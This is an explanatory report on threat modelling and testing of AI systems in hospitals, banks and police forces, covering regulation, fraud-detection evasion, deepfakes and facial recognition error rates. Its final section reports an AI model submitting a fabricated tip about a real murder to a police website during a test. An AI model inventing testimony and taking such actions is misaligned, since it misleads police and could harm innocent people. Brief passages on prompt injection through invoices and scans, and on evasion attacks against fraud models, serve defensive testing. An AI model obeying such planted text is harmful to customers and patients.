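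An analysis that starts from a loss can find threats that the paper does not describe. For example, if a patient's condition gets worse at home and nobody responds, the sensor may have slipped off, the phone may have lost its connection, or the doctor may have received too many alerts to read them all. The paper omits these causes partly because it analyses only the machine-learning components in detail. It mentions drift as a reason for monitoring the model's accuracy, but it treats the monitoring as something to protect from attackers.

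Four experts from the researchers' professional networks reviewed the analysis and agreed that the threats were relevant. They also asked for a description of each threat's impact and said the analysis left out insiders and human error. It also leaves out models bought from outside suppliers, which most hospitals use. A hospital could add four columns to the list of threats: which patients would be harmed, how they would be harmed, how soon anyone would notice, and who would respond.

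### What US device law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security requirements for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Companies that apply to sell one must submit plans for dealing with vulnerabilities, show that their processes give reasonable assurance of security, and provide a software bill of materials.

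FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), recommends a threat model that states its assumptions and covers the whole system around the device, from its supply chain to its disposal. The law does not prescribe a form of threat model, and manufacturers may meet it in other ways. The guidance recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay data. A manufacturer that followed this advice would have to plan for the attack on surgical video, even if few criminals have tried it.

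The guidance also recommends the "multi-patient harm view" that Shostack mentions, in which the manufacturer explains how it would prevent or respond to an attack that affects many patients at once. Its example is a network of bedside monitors that all restart together, with too few staff to watch the patients in the meantime. For an AI device, the equivalent might be an altered model that misreads scans at every hospital that uses it.

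The FDA advises manufacturers to assess security and safety risks separately but link the two. It holds that the probability of an attack can't be estimated from past data, so it asks how easily someone could exploit a weakness. This is more sensible than ranking risks by a guess such as "once in 1,000 years". A hospital can still use frequencies for scanner faults, because past faults are recorded.

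The agency recommends that manufacturers test for misuse and unexpected inputs, then run penetration tests, in which people try to break in. Hidden text in a scan would count as an unexpected input. The penetration test report should describe the testers' expertise and independence, and the scope, duration, methods and findings. After release, manufacturers should test at regular intervals, such as every year. Lee and colleagues nevertheless criticise US and European rules for not requiring tests of how AI withstands deliberate attack. A hospital should ask the manufacturer whether its testers tried prompt injection, and request the original report.

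Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned changes to an AI device when it first applies for permission to sell it. It can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each, though other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). This lets manufacturers correct a model faster, but an update can also reach a hospital without a fresh review by the agency. The hospital should ask for the plan, and for notice of each update early enough to test the new version on its own letters or scans.

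The FDA has not finished its broader guidance on AI devices. Its guidance agenda puts the final version of a document on managing these devices throughout their life on the "B-list", behind its main priorities.

### Tools outside the device rules, and the position in the EU

Many hospital tools are not medical devices under US law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administration and, under certain conditions, software that stores patient records, so a tool that only types up a consultation is usually not a device. The Act also excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves and the software does not analyse medical images. A tool that finds tumours on scans is therefore a device.

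The referral assistant is harder to classify. Its supplier might describe it as administrative, but its labels depend on a medical judgement, and no clinician reviews the letters it marks as routine. The hospital should get the supplier's reasoning in writing before buying the product. If the product falls outside the device rules, the contract is the hospital's main way to get a threat model, test reports and notice of changes.

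In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to consider information security when they develop software, and to state the minimum security measures it needs. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds that providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk must, where appropriate, address attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead a model. The AI Act's requirements did not yet apply to AI in medical devices in December 2026, so a European hospital that wants evidence of testing against these attacks still has to ask for it.

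## Finance

Banks face deliberate attacks every day because anyone who gets a stolen card past a fraud model makes money, whereas few people would gain from deceiving a hospital's triage model. Banks also have more practice at testing than most hospitals, and regulators require some of them to let hired attackers try to break into their live systems. But these tests mostly cover computer security, so a bank can pass them without learning whether its AI makes good decisions.

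### Five uses of AI in a bank

| Use | Loss to start from | Likely cause | Fault to inject | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | Customers lose their savings, or cannot pay for essentials | Criminals who change method after each refusal | Invented frauds that use a new method | Fixed rules and lower payment limits |
| Credit decisions | The bank refuses sound applicants, or lends to people who cannot repay | Coached applicants; a recession unlike the training data | Applications with inflated incomes | Loan officers decide |
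| Identity checks | A criminal opens an account in someone else's name | Deepfake video and forged documents | A fake video in place of the camera's picture | A check in a branch |
| Trading | Losses grow faster than staff can react | A bad update, old prices or other firms' models | Yesterday's prices sent as today's | Block new orders; traders close positions by hand |
| Customer-facing agent | The agent pays the wrong person | Hidden text in an invoice | An instruction in a payment reference | Staff on the telephone |

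The impact tolerances differ widely. A mortgage applicant can wait a day for a loan officer, but a shopper at a till needs an answer within seconds, so the fallback for fraud detection has to be automatic. For trading, the bank should set its tolerance in both minutes of disruption and money lost. The US firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012, after a technician failed to copy new code to one of its eight order-routing servers. No AI was involved, but a bad update to a trading model could cause similar losses.

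Mistakes take longest to show up in credit models. A loan may take a year or more to go bad, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. It can get some evidence by approving a small random share of applicants just below its cut-off, but some of those loans will go bad.

### Why fraudsters keep adapting

Fraudsters learn from every attempt because the bank accepts or refuses a payment within seconds. They can then change the amount, the shop or the time of day and try again with another stolen card. They lose one card number if an attempt fails and get money immediately if it succeeds, so they risk little by trying to evade detection.

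*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) simulates an attacker who trains a substitute for the bank's model, adjusts fraudulent payments until the substitute accepts them, and then sends them to the real model. On data from two banks, between 60% and 100% of the attacks evaded detection, depending on the fraud detector. Knowing more about the detector made little difference unless the attacker knew everything, so a bank gains little by keeping only some of the details secret.

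In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues adapted attacks designed for images to transaction records. They reported a perfect success rate, with changes that human analysts were less likely to notice. The study did not measure how often criminals use such methods. At a real bank, an attacker would also have to pass other checks, such as payment limits and calls from staff to customers.

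### Why the number of alerts hides an attack

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine payments. Criminals then find a method that cuts detection to 60%:

| Each day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frauds caught | 800 | 600 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 400 |
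| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Total alerts | 5,795 | 5,595 |
| Share of alerts that are frauds | 13.8% | 10.7% |

Twice as many frauds now get through, but the number of alerts falls by only 3.5%, because most alerts are false alarms, which the new method does not affect. A day with 3.5% fewer payments would produce the same drop. If the false alarm rate rose from 0.5% to 0.52%, the total would not fall at all.

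The number of frauds caught is more informative, because it drops by a quarter. But it would drop just as much if criminals had attempted a quarter fewer frauds, so a manager could easily mistake the attack for a fall in attempted fraud. To tell the two apart, the bank needs to know how many frauds it missed, which it usually learns from its customers.

Customers often report fraud late. Some notice a strange payment only when they read their monthly statement, and scam victims may trust the scammer for weeks. The bank then has to investigate. If every report took 30 days, 6,000 extra frauds would get through before the first sign of the attack arrived.

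The delay can also damage the next version of the model. Over those 30 days, the bank would record 12,000 missed frauds as genuine payments. If it retrained the model on those records, the model would learn to treat the new method as normal. The bank should therefore leave recent payments out of the training data until customers have had time to complain.

Random sampling, which shows the hospital its error rate, is a poor way to detect a change here because missed frauds are so rare. Among payments without an alert, the proportion of frauds would rise from about one in 5,000 to one in 2,500. Staff who checked 1,000 such payments a day would find one fraud every two and a half days instead of one every five. They would need weeks to be confident that anything had changed.

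Two other measures work faster. The bank can count same-day reports separately. If 5% of victims call on the day of the payment, these calls would rise from about 10 a day to 20, so after three days the bank would have received about 60 instead of the expected 30. It can also plant test frauds using accounts it controls. If it plants 200 a day, the model would normally catch about 160, and a fall to 120 would be obvious on the first day. But the test frauds reveal an attack only if they use the same method as the criminals, so somebody has to keep inventing new ones.

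### Deepfakes in identity checks

Many banks let people open an account by photographing an identity document and filming their own face. Software compares the two and checks that the face belongs to a live person. A criminal can hold a screen up to the camera, or feed a fabricated video into the app in place of the camera feed. The second method avoids checks that look for the edges or glare of a screen. Because the camera is on the criminal's phone, the bank's threat model should put a trust boundary between the phone and the bank.

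In 2023, Hong Kong police described a group that used eight lost identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts, and that used deepfakes to trick facial recognition at least 20 times. In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, particularly in identity documents. These reports cover only detected cases. A successful deepfake looks like an ordinary new customer until the criminal uses the account, so nobody can calculate a reliable success rate from them.

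A supplier may report how well its detector recognises deepfakes in test videos. The bank also needs to test the whole identity check by feeding in fake video through a modified phone, and to repeat the test as video generators improve. It should also count how many genuine customers the check rejects, since a stricter setting will reject more of them.

Criminals can use deepfakes against staff as well. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues. The safest defence is for staff to call the person back on a number they already have before making a large payment, because this check does not depend on spotting the fake.

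### Agents that handle money

In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published survey results on AI agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions under human control. On a separate question about agents that act for themselves, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

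An AI agent that reads a customer's transactions also reads text from strangers, because anyone who sends the customer a penny can write the payment reference. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) cites an International Monetary Fund analysis of a related difficulty, which is that AI systems are probabilistic, whereas payment systems have to produce the same, legally certain outcome every time. A bank can keep the agent separate from the payment system by letting it draft a payment while ordinary software checks that the payee is on a list the customer has approved and that the amount is within a fixed limit.

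Customers may also use their own AI agents. Business Quarter reports that some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, and that nobody has settled who is liable when an automated transaction goes wrong. A bank needs a record of which agent started a payment, for whom and with what authority. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters the regulator would apply its existing rules, including those that hold senior managers responsible.

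These agents could also cause the fraud model to flag genuine payments, because they may pay at odd hours and in quick succession. If they made 2% of the genuine payments in the worked case and the model flagged one in ten of those, the bank would get about 1,900 extra alerts a day, nearly ten times the drop in alerts caused by evasion.

### Penetration tests based on intelligence

CBEST, which the Bank of England launched in 2014, tests whether a firm could withstand the attackers most likely to target it. It has four phases:

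1. **Initiation.** The firm and its regulator agree which important services to test. A small control group inside the firm knows about the test, and the security team does not.
2. **Threat intelligence.** A specialist company studies who might attack the firm, how they work and what they could learn about it from outside. It turns this into scenarios.
3. **Penetration testing.** Accredited testers follow the scenarios against the firm's live systems. They record how far they get and whether the security team notices and responds.
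4. **Closure.** The firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and its supervisors follow it up.

The European Central Bank's 2018 TIBER-EU framework uses much the same process. At the end, the attackers and defenders review the test together, so the defenders learn what they missed.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration tests at least every three years. These tests must be run on live systems, with an attack phase of at least 12 weeks. DORA also requires all but the smallest firms to run simpler tests every year on the systems that support their critical functions. The European Central Bank updated TIBER-EU, the EU framework for threat-led tests, in 2025 to match DORA.

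Such a test might show that an intruder can reach the fraud model and switch it off. It will not normally show that the model misses 40% of frauds, because a fraudster can exploit that weakness without breaking in. A bank can find out by including evasion in the test's scope and letting the testers send invented fraudulent payments through the normal channels.

Testers who work only at human speed can also misjudge attackers who use AI. The Bank is updating CBEST to reflect attackers' changing abilities, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The trade body UK Finance says the Bank is considering AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS, another of its testing schemes.

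### Simulations and stress tests

A penetration test examines one firm, but an attack or outage may affect many at once. In a sector simulation such as the UK's SIMEX, staff from banks, market operators and public authorities work through a fictional incident and decide what to do as new information arrives. The exercise tests whether they can contact each other and agree on a response. In October 2026, according to Business Quarter, an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider.

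The Bank uses its Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST) to assess whether the financial system as a whole could cope with a severe but plausible incident. The Bank describes the incident, and each firm works out which of its services would stop and how it would restore them. The Bank can then consider how the combined delays would affect financial stability. For example, one bank might manage a day without payments, but companies could be unable to pay wages if the same thing happened to ten banks at once.

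| Test | Does it test the bank's own AI? | Does it test the bank against attackers who use AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Validation of a model | Yes | Only if the validators add attacks |
| CBEST, TIBER-EU and DORA penetration tests | Only if the AI is in scope | Yes, if the testers have comparable tools |
| Sector simulations | Only as a service that might fail | Yes, if the scenario includes them, but only the human response |
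| CORST in 2027 | Not its main purpose | Yes, on the Bank's published plans |
| Planted frauds and fake identity videos | Yes | Yes, if the testers use AI to make them |

### What the Bank of England reported in 2026

The Bank's July report concentrated on cyberattacks, because advanced AI models had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It set out three scenarios:

- In the best case, defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them.
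- In the middle case, large firms protect themselves well, but a failure at a shared supplier or in a sector such as telecoms affects many of them at once.
- In the worst case, known flaws accumulate faster than firms can fix them, and disruption spreads through payments and trading.

Even the best case involves more outages, because every fix is a change that can go wrong. The Bank of England gives the example of Mozilla, which fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times the usual number. Suppose one software change in 500 causes an outage. A bank that makes 50 changes a month would have one outage every ten months, but at 500 changes, it would have one every month. Banks that patch faster therefore also need faster testing and a reliable way to undo each change.

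The report asks whether some services need stronger means of recovery, such as rebuilding systems from scratch in an isolated environment or keeping a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service. It also notes that the simulated networks on which the AI models succeeded had no active defenders. The AI Security Institute's December test still had none.

Some evidence also comes from real attacks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike assessed a hack on South Korean banks and concluded that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code.

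The November report set out plans to address these concerns. Business Quarter reports that the 2027 CORST will include a scenario involving frontier AI (the most capable models). In December 2026, a separate exercise will test how financial authorities coordinate their responses to several simultaneous AI-related incidents. The Bank and the other UK regulators are also consulting until 26 February 2027 on cyber risk guidance that explains existing rules without adding new ones.

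In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risk over the following two years. This figure combines "moderate" with "high" and records expectations, so it does not measure how much the danger has grown. Concern about cyberattacks was already widespread before the newest models appeared. In a survey of 57 firms in January and February 2026, 82% named cyberattack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system, according to the Bank's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026) and its July report.

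### The G7's simulated attacks

An AI-assisted attack on banks could spread across borders before regulators have time to confer. The G7's cyber experts held a cross-border exercise on 18 May 2026, according to the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). After finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok in October, Japan's finance minister announced further exercises on AI risks. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) describes these as tabletop exercises, with no date yet.

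G7 finance ministries and central banks will hold joint cyberattack exercises to check how quickly they can detect an incident, share information and coordinate a response, according to InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026). Private firms may take part in some scenarios, and probably should, because banks and payment companies run most of the systems the authorities would be trying to restore.

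### Rules for the bank's own models

Banks' own models come under a different set of rules, on model risk: the chance that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. US regulators published the best-known version in 2011, under the reference SR 11-7. It asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who are independent of the model's developers and have enough influence to get it changed. These people check three things:

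- whether the model's design and data make sense for its purpose
- whether it still works as intended once it is in use
- whether its predictions match what later happened

This suits credit and pricing models well, but the third check on the fraud model in the worked case depends on reports that arrive a month late. The guidance recommended reviewing each model at least once a year, but a fraudster can change methods in an afternoon. Validators should therefore add attacks and planted frauds to their checks, and run them far more often.

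The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The new guidance keeps the main principles but excludes generative and agentic AI. It would normally still cover a fraud classifier but would not cover an agent that talks to customers, although the agent's behaviour is harder to predict. Anand and colleagues report that US regulators are nonetheless asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, has also drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, including testing and incident management. Until the rules are firmer, a bank can voluntarily apply the 2011 checks to its agents and add tests for prompt injection, which those checks do not cover.

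### When many firms share one model

Every bank could follow these rules and still contribute to a failure that none of them can see. Outside suppliers' AI is already in 53% of UK financial firms' "high-materiality" systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of heavy reliance on a few suppliers. A shared supplier can take many services down together, as with the hospital's backup assistant. A shared model can also make the same mistake everywhere it is used, even while it is working normally.

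Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all ten would refuse only one such applicant in ten billion. If they used the same model with the same data and cut-off, they would all refuse the same one in ten. Real lenders fall somewhere between these extremes because their data and policies differ.

Fraud models have the same problem. If ten banks like the one in the worked case shared a model, one evasion method would let through 2,000 extra frauds a day. A bank that compared its results with the other nine would find nothing unusual. The banks could reduce the danger by sharing reports of new evasion methods within hours, and by adding their own rules, which criminals could not test at another bank.

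In trading, the worry is that similar AI models will sell the same assets at the same time. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's November assessment considered this possible even if every AI agent worked as intended, although it judged that agents had so far seen limited use in the most important financial functions. A bank cannot test for this risk alone, because the losses depend on what other firms' models do. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are therefore running Project Logos, in which agents built on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is also considering AI as the subject of its next system-wide exercise, which would examine how firms' reactions affect each other. As of October, it had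 not decided.

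## Law enforcement

Banks discover many of their mistakes from customer complaints, but someone police software wrongly flags may never learn that software was involved, and would have to complain to the organisation that suspects them. In policing, the person harmed is often the subject of the system rather than its user, so the threat modelling team should include someone such as a defence lawyer.

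Authorised users are a larger threat in law enforcement than in most settings. The Associated Press found that misuse of police databases led to more than 325 firings, suspensions and resignations of US officers between 2013 and 2015. A force can require a case number for every search and have an outsider check a random sample of searches against the case files. To test that audit, a supervisor could run a few searches under invented case numbers and see whether anyone asks about them.

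Police forces keep watchlists and settings secret so that suspects cannot avoid detection. This is often reasonable, but it prevents researchers and defence lawyers from finding faults. A force therefore needs independent testers who can see everything and are free to publish the error rates.

### Five police tools

| Tool | Loss to start from | Likely cause | Fault to inject | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
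| Facial recognition | Police arrest an innocent person | A lookalike, or a blurred image | A search for someone who is not in the database | Witnesses and ordinary detective work |
| Predictive policing | Police repeatedly stop people in one district without good reason | Records that reflect where patrols went | Extra invented records for one district, in a copy | Patrols based on calls from the public |
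| Gunshot detection | Officers expecting gunfire hurt a bystander, or a shooting gets no response | Fireworks, or a dead sensor | Recorded fireworks; a disconnected sensor | Emergency calls |
| Report-writing tool | A court relies on something that did not happen | Background speech; an officer who signs without reading | A false sentence in the draft for a training case | Officers write their own reports |
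| Tip line | Police pursue an innocent person or miss a real witness | Automated messages | Test tips that only the testers can recognise | A telephone line |

In 2021, Chicago's inspector general reported that police had found evidence of a gun crime after about 9% of 50,176 alerts from the ShotSpotter gunshot detection system. Some of the other alerts may also have been real, because a shooting can leave no trace. But a force that trains officers to treat an alert as proof of gunfire puts people nearby in more danger. Comparing alerts with hospital records of gunshot wounds would show how many shootings the sensors miss.

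Report-writing tools turn audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, so anything the microphone picks up crosses a trust boundary. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. That mistake was obvious, but an officer might not notice if the tool attributed a film character's threat to a suspect. The force should keep the recording and the first draft so that the defence can compare them with the signed report.

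### Testing live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist and raises an alert when the similarity score exceeds a threshold. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), written for the UK's National Physical Laboratory, tested the software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using.

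In July and August 2022, 405 acting extras and police cadets walked through crowds past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The laboratory later replayed the video, which contained about 4,000 of these passes. It measured recognition by adding the volunteers' photos to about 178,000 custody photos of other people, and measured false matches using the custody photos alone.

At its default threshold of 0.60, the software recognised the volunteers on 89% of passes and wrongly matched them on 0.30%. Real watchlists are smaller, so there are fewer chances of a false match. Mansfield therefore divided the 0.30% by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a watchlist of 10,000 photos. The result is 0.017%, or about one person in 6,000.

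Recognition rates were 91% for Asian volunteers, 89% for White volunteers and 86% for Black volunteers, but the differences were not statistically significant. Crowding had a clearer effect. On the busiest day, the software recognised people shorter than 170 cm on 77% of passes and taller people on 91%, probably because others blocked the camera's view of shorter people.

Only seven volunteers had a false match at a threshold of 0.60. None of them was White, although White volunteers made 45% of the passes. Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, but seven people are too few to show much. At a looser threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly matched 33 people, including 22 Black and 3 White volunteers, and the difference was statistically significant. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above.

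The study also recorded an unplanned resilience test when the cameras in Cardiff failed in extreme heat. Staff set up the replacement in a hurry, and it recognised far fewer people until the testers adjusted the software's settings. A force should test its spare equipment before relying on it.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are on a watchlist of 10,000 photos. With Mansfield's figures for the default threshold, the expected alerts are:

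True alerts: 10 × 89% ≈ 9

False alerts: 99,990 × 0.017% ≈ 17

About two in three alerts would be wrong, even though the software wrongly flags only one passer-by in 6,000, because innocent people far outnumber wanted ones.

A looser threshold makes this worse. The next table uses Mansfield's results for one fixed set of face-detection settings, under which the software recognised slightly fewer people at 0.60:

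| Threshold | Wanted people detected, out of 10 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 7.9 | Fewer than 4 | At least 66% |
| 0.60 | 8.5 | 14 | 38% |
| 0.58 | 8.8 | 27 | 25% |
| 0.56 | 9.4 | 65 | 13% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 would find about one more wanted person and cause 51 more false alerts. The share of correct alerts also depends on how many wanted people pass the chosen location. If 100 passed instead of 10, the 0.60 threshold would give 89 true alerts and 17 false ones, so 84% of alerts would be correct with the same software.

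The software produced no false matches at 0.64, but this result is weaker than it looks. By the rule of three, 4,000 passes without a false match rule out a rate above 0.075%, or about 0.004% for the smaller watchlist, but the passes came from only about 400 people, and someone who resembles a custody photo may match it every time. Counting people instead of passes gives a bound ten times as high, or about 40 false alerts per 100,000 people for the smaller watchlist.

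### The police case

Results from street deployments are better than that bound. The Met reported 962 arrests following live facial recognition alerts in the year to September 2025, with 10 false alerts among more than 3 million faces. At Mansfield's rate for the default threshold, there would have been about 500 false alerts. The Met uses the stricter threshold of 0.64, which probably explains most of the difference. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a rate, but the result fits the pattern at looser thresholds.

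Police argue that the cameras find dangerous people whom officers would otherwise walk past. One man they stopped in January 2025 was a registered sex offender who was with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order. The number of arrests does not show how many of these people the Met would have caught anyway. The Met could find out by choosing deployment days at random and comparing arrests of wanted people on days with and without the cameras.

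Even a few false alerts can do harm if officers handle them badly. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge detained Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for almost half an hour after a false match. They asked for his fingerprints even though he had shown them identification. A force can test how its officers respond by sending them false alerts about volunteers and timing how long they take to let the person go.

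### The national database search

After a crime, police also use software to compare a photo of an unknown suspect with those in the Police National Database. The database holds more than 19 million custody photos, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Officers then review the possible matches the software returns.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated this software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, with photos of 401 volunteers from the earlier study and about 180,000 custody photos. When the right person was in the database, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But with no threshold set, it also returned wrong candidates when the right person was not in the database.

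The laboratory ran another 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, and measured how often the software returned a candidate above various thresholds:

| Person in the search photo | False match at 0.8 | False match at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% |
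| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rates for men and women combined were 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At 0.9, the software made no false matches in any group, but it found only 91.9% of the people it should have found, and 83.0% of Black men.

The laboratory points out that a false match harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the search photo. At the same threshold, false matches are probably more common in real searches than in the test, because the national database has about 100 times as many photos, although its mix of people also differs.

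The contracts for the tests date from March 2024, according to a Home Office minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2025), but the Home Office published the results only in December 2025. Police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year, according to Liberty Investigates, and had raised the threshold to reduce it. They reversed the change after forces complained that searches produced fewer potential suspects. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%, but that fall alone does not show how many of the missing matches were real leads.

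In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data regulator's deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had used facial recognition without adequate safeguards. The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, to be tested in early 2026, and had asked the police inspectorate to review how forces use the technology (Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*).

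### What the tests leave out

NIST has tested far more face recognition software. In 2018 it found that the best algorithms failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. Its 2019 study of 189 algorithms found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, though some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference. NIST now updates its results as suppliers submit new software, so a force should look up the exact version it runs. The Police National Database was using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the company was already selling 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias.

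Results for one product do not apply to another either. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has since evaluated a newer live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, using the volunteers' images from 2022. Reusing the images makes products easier to compare but repeats any gaps in the original set.

One gap in the testing is poor-quality images. The 2022 study included few blurred photos because photographers usually retook them, and it did not cover ageing because they took all of a volunteer's photos within a day or two. Images from a crime scene are often dark, old or taken from above. In 2017, New York detectives who got no useful match from a poor image searched with a photo of the actor Woody Harrelson instead, because they thought the suspect looked like him. They arrested a man from the resulting list.

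Both UK studies also excluded officers' decisions about a match. In an Australian experiment published in 2015, staff who used such candidate lists to check passport applications were wrong about half the time, no better than untrained students. Specialist examiners did better. A force can test its own staff with lists that do not contain the right person and count how often they choose someone anyway.

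### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, for a theft he had not committed. They held him for about 30 hours. A threat model that started from the loss "police arrest an innocent person" would have placed a check at each step:

| What happened | Missing check |
|---|---|
| A shop's security camera recorded a poor image of a man stealing watches worth $3,800 | A minimum image quality, below which police do not search |
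| A search of state photos led an examiner to Williams's old driving licence | A second examiner who does not know the first one's choice |
| Police put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had only watched the video | No line-up without separate evidence, and only for people who saw the thief |
| A detective obtained an arrest warrant | A supervisor who checks where the suspect was and what the warrant application leaves out |
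| Officers arrested Williams and took him to a detention centre | A comparison of Williams with the image before they detained him |

The search result came with a written warning that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest, but nothing in the procedure enforced the warning. The line-up seemed to confirm the match but added no independent evidence. The software had picked out someone who resembled the man in the video, so a person who had seen only the video was likely to choose the same suspect.

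Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000. A face match alone is no longer enough for its police to arrest someone or hold a line-up.

### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen. Some of those records exist only because officers were there to see the crime, so sending officers to a forecast location can produce new records that seem to confirm the forecast.

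Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but police have recorded 60 offences in Northside and 40 in Southside. A force that uses these records as its forecast and assigns patrols in proportion sends 60% of them to Northside. If officers find offences in proportion to the time they spend looking, about 60% of the next week's records will also come from Northside. The forecast looks accurate every week, so the force never learns that both districts have the same amount of drug dealing.

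A small real difference in crime between districts can grow into a large difference in patrols. If Northside has 10% more drug dealing and the force sets each week's patrols according to the previous week's records, the ratio of Northside's patrols to the other district's rises by 10% a week. After 12 weeks, it has risen from 1.5 to about 4.7. Northside then gets 82% of the patrols, although only 52% of the dealing happens there.

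In 2016, the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published forecasting algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. It would have directed police at Black residents about twice as often as at White residents, although survey data suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates.

Developers reply that their products forecast crimes such as burglary, which victims report whether or not a patrol is nearby. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, patrols that followed the software's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, and the ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly from the mix on days when analysts chose the locations. The researchers included founders of the company that sold the software. But the news site The Markup compared 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crime reports and found that fewer than 1 in 200 were right.

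A force can test for a feedback loop in three ways:

- Simulate two districts with equal crime, start with uneven records, and let the software assign patrols for a year. The split should move towards 50:50.
- Send one patrol in ten to a place chosen at random, and estimate each district's crime from those patrols alone.
- Compare the forecasts with evidence that does not depend on patrols, such as victim surveys.

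Calls from the public are also useful, but people who distrust the police may not call.

### A false tip from an AI model

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It was in a test that required it to make up and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In the tip, the model claimed to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It left the name and contact fields blank.

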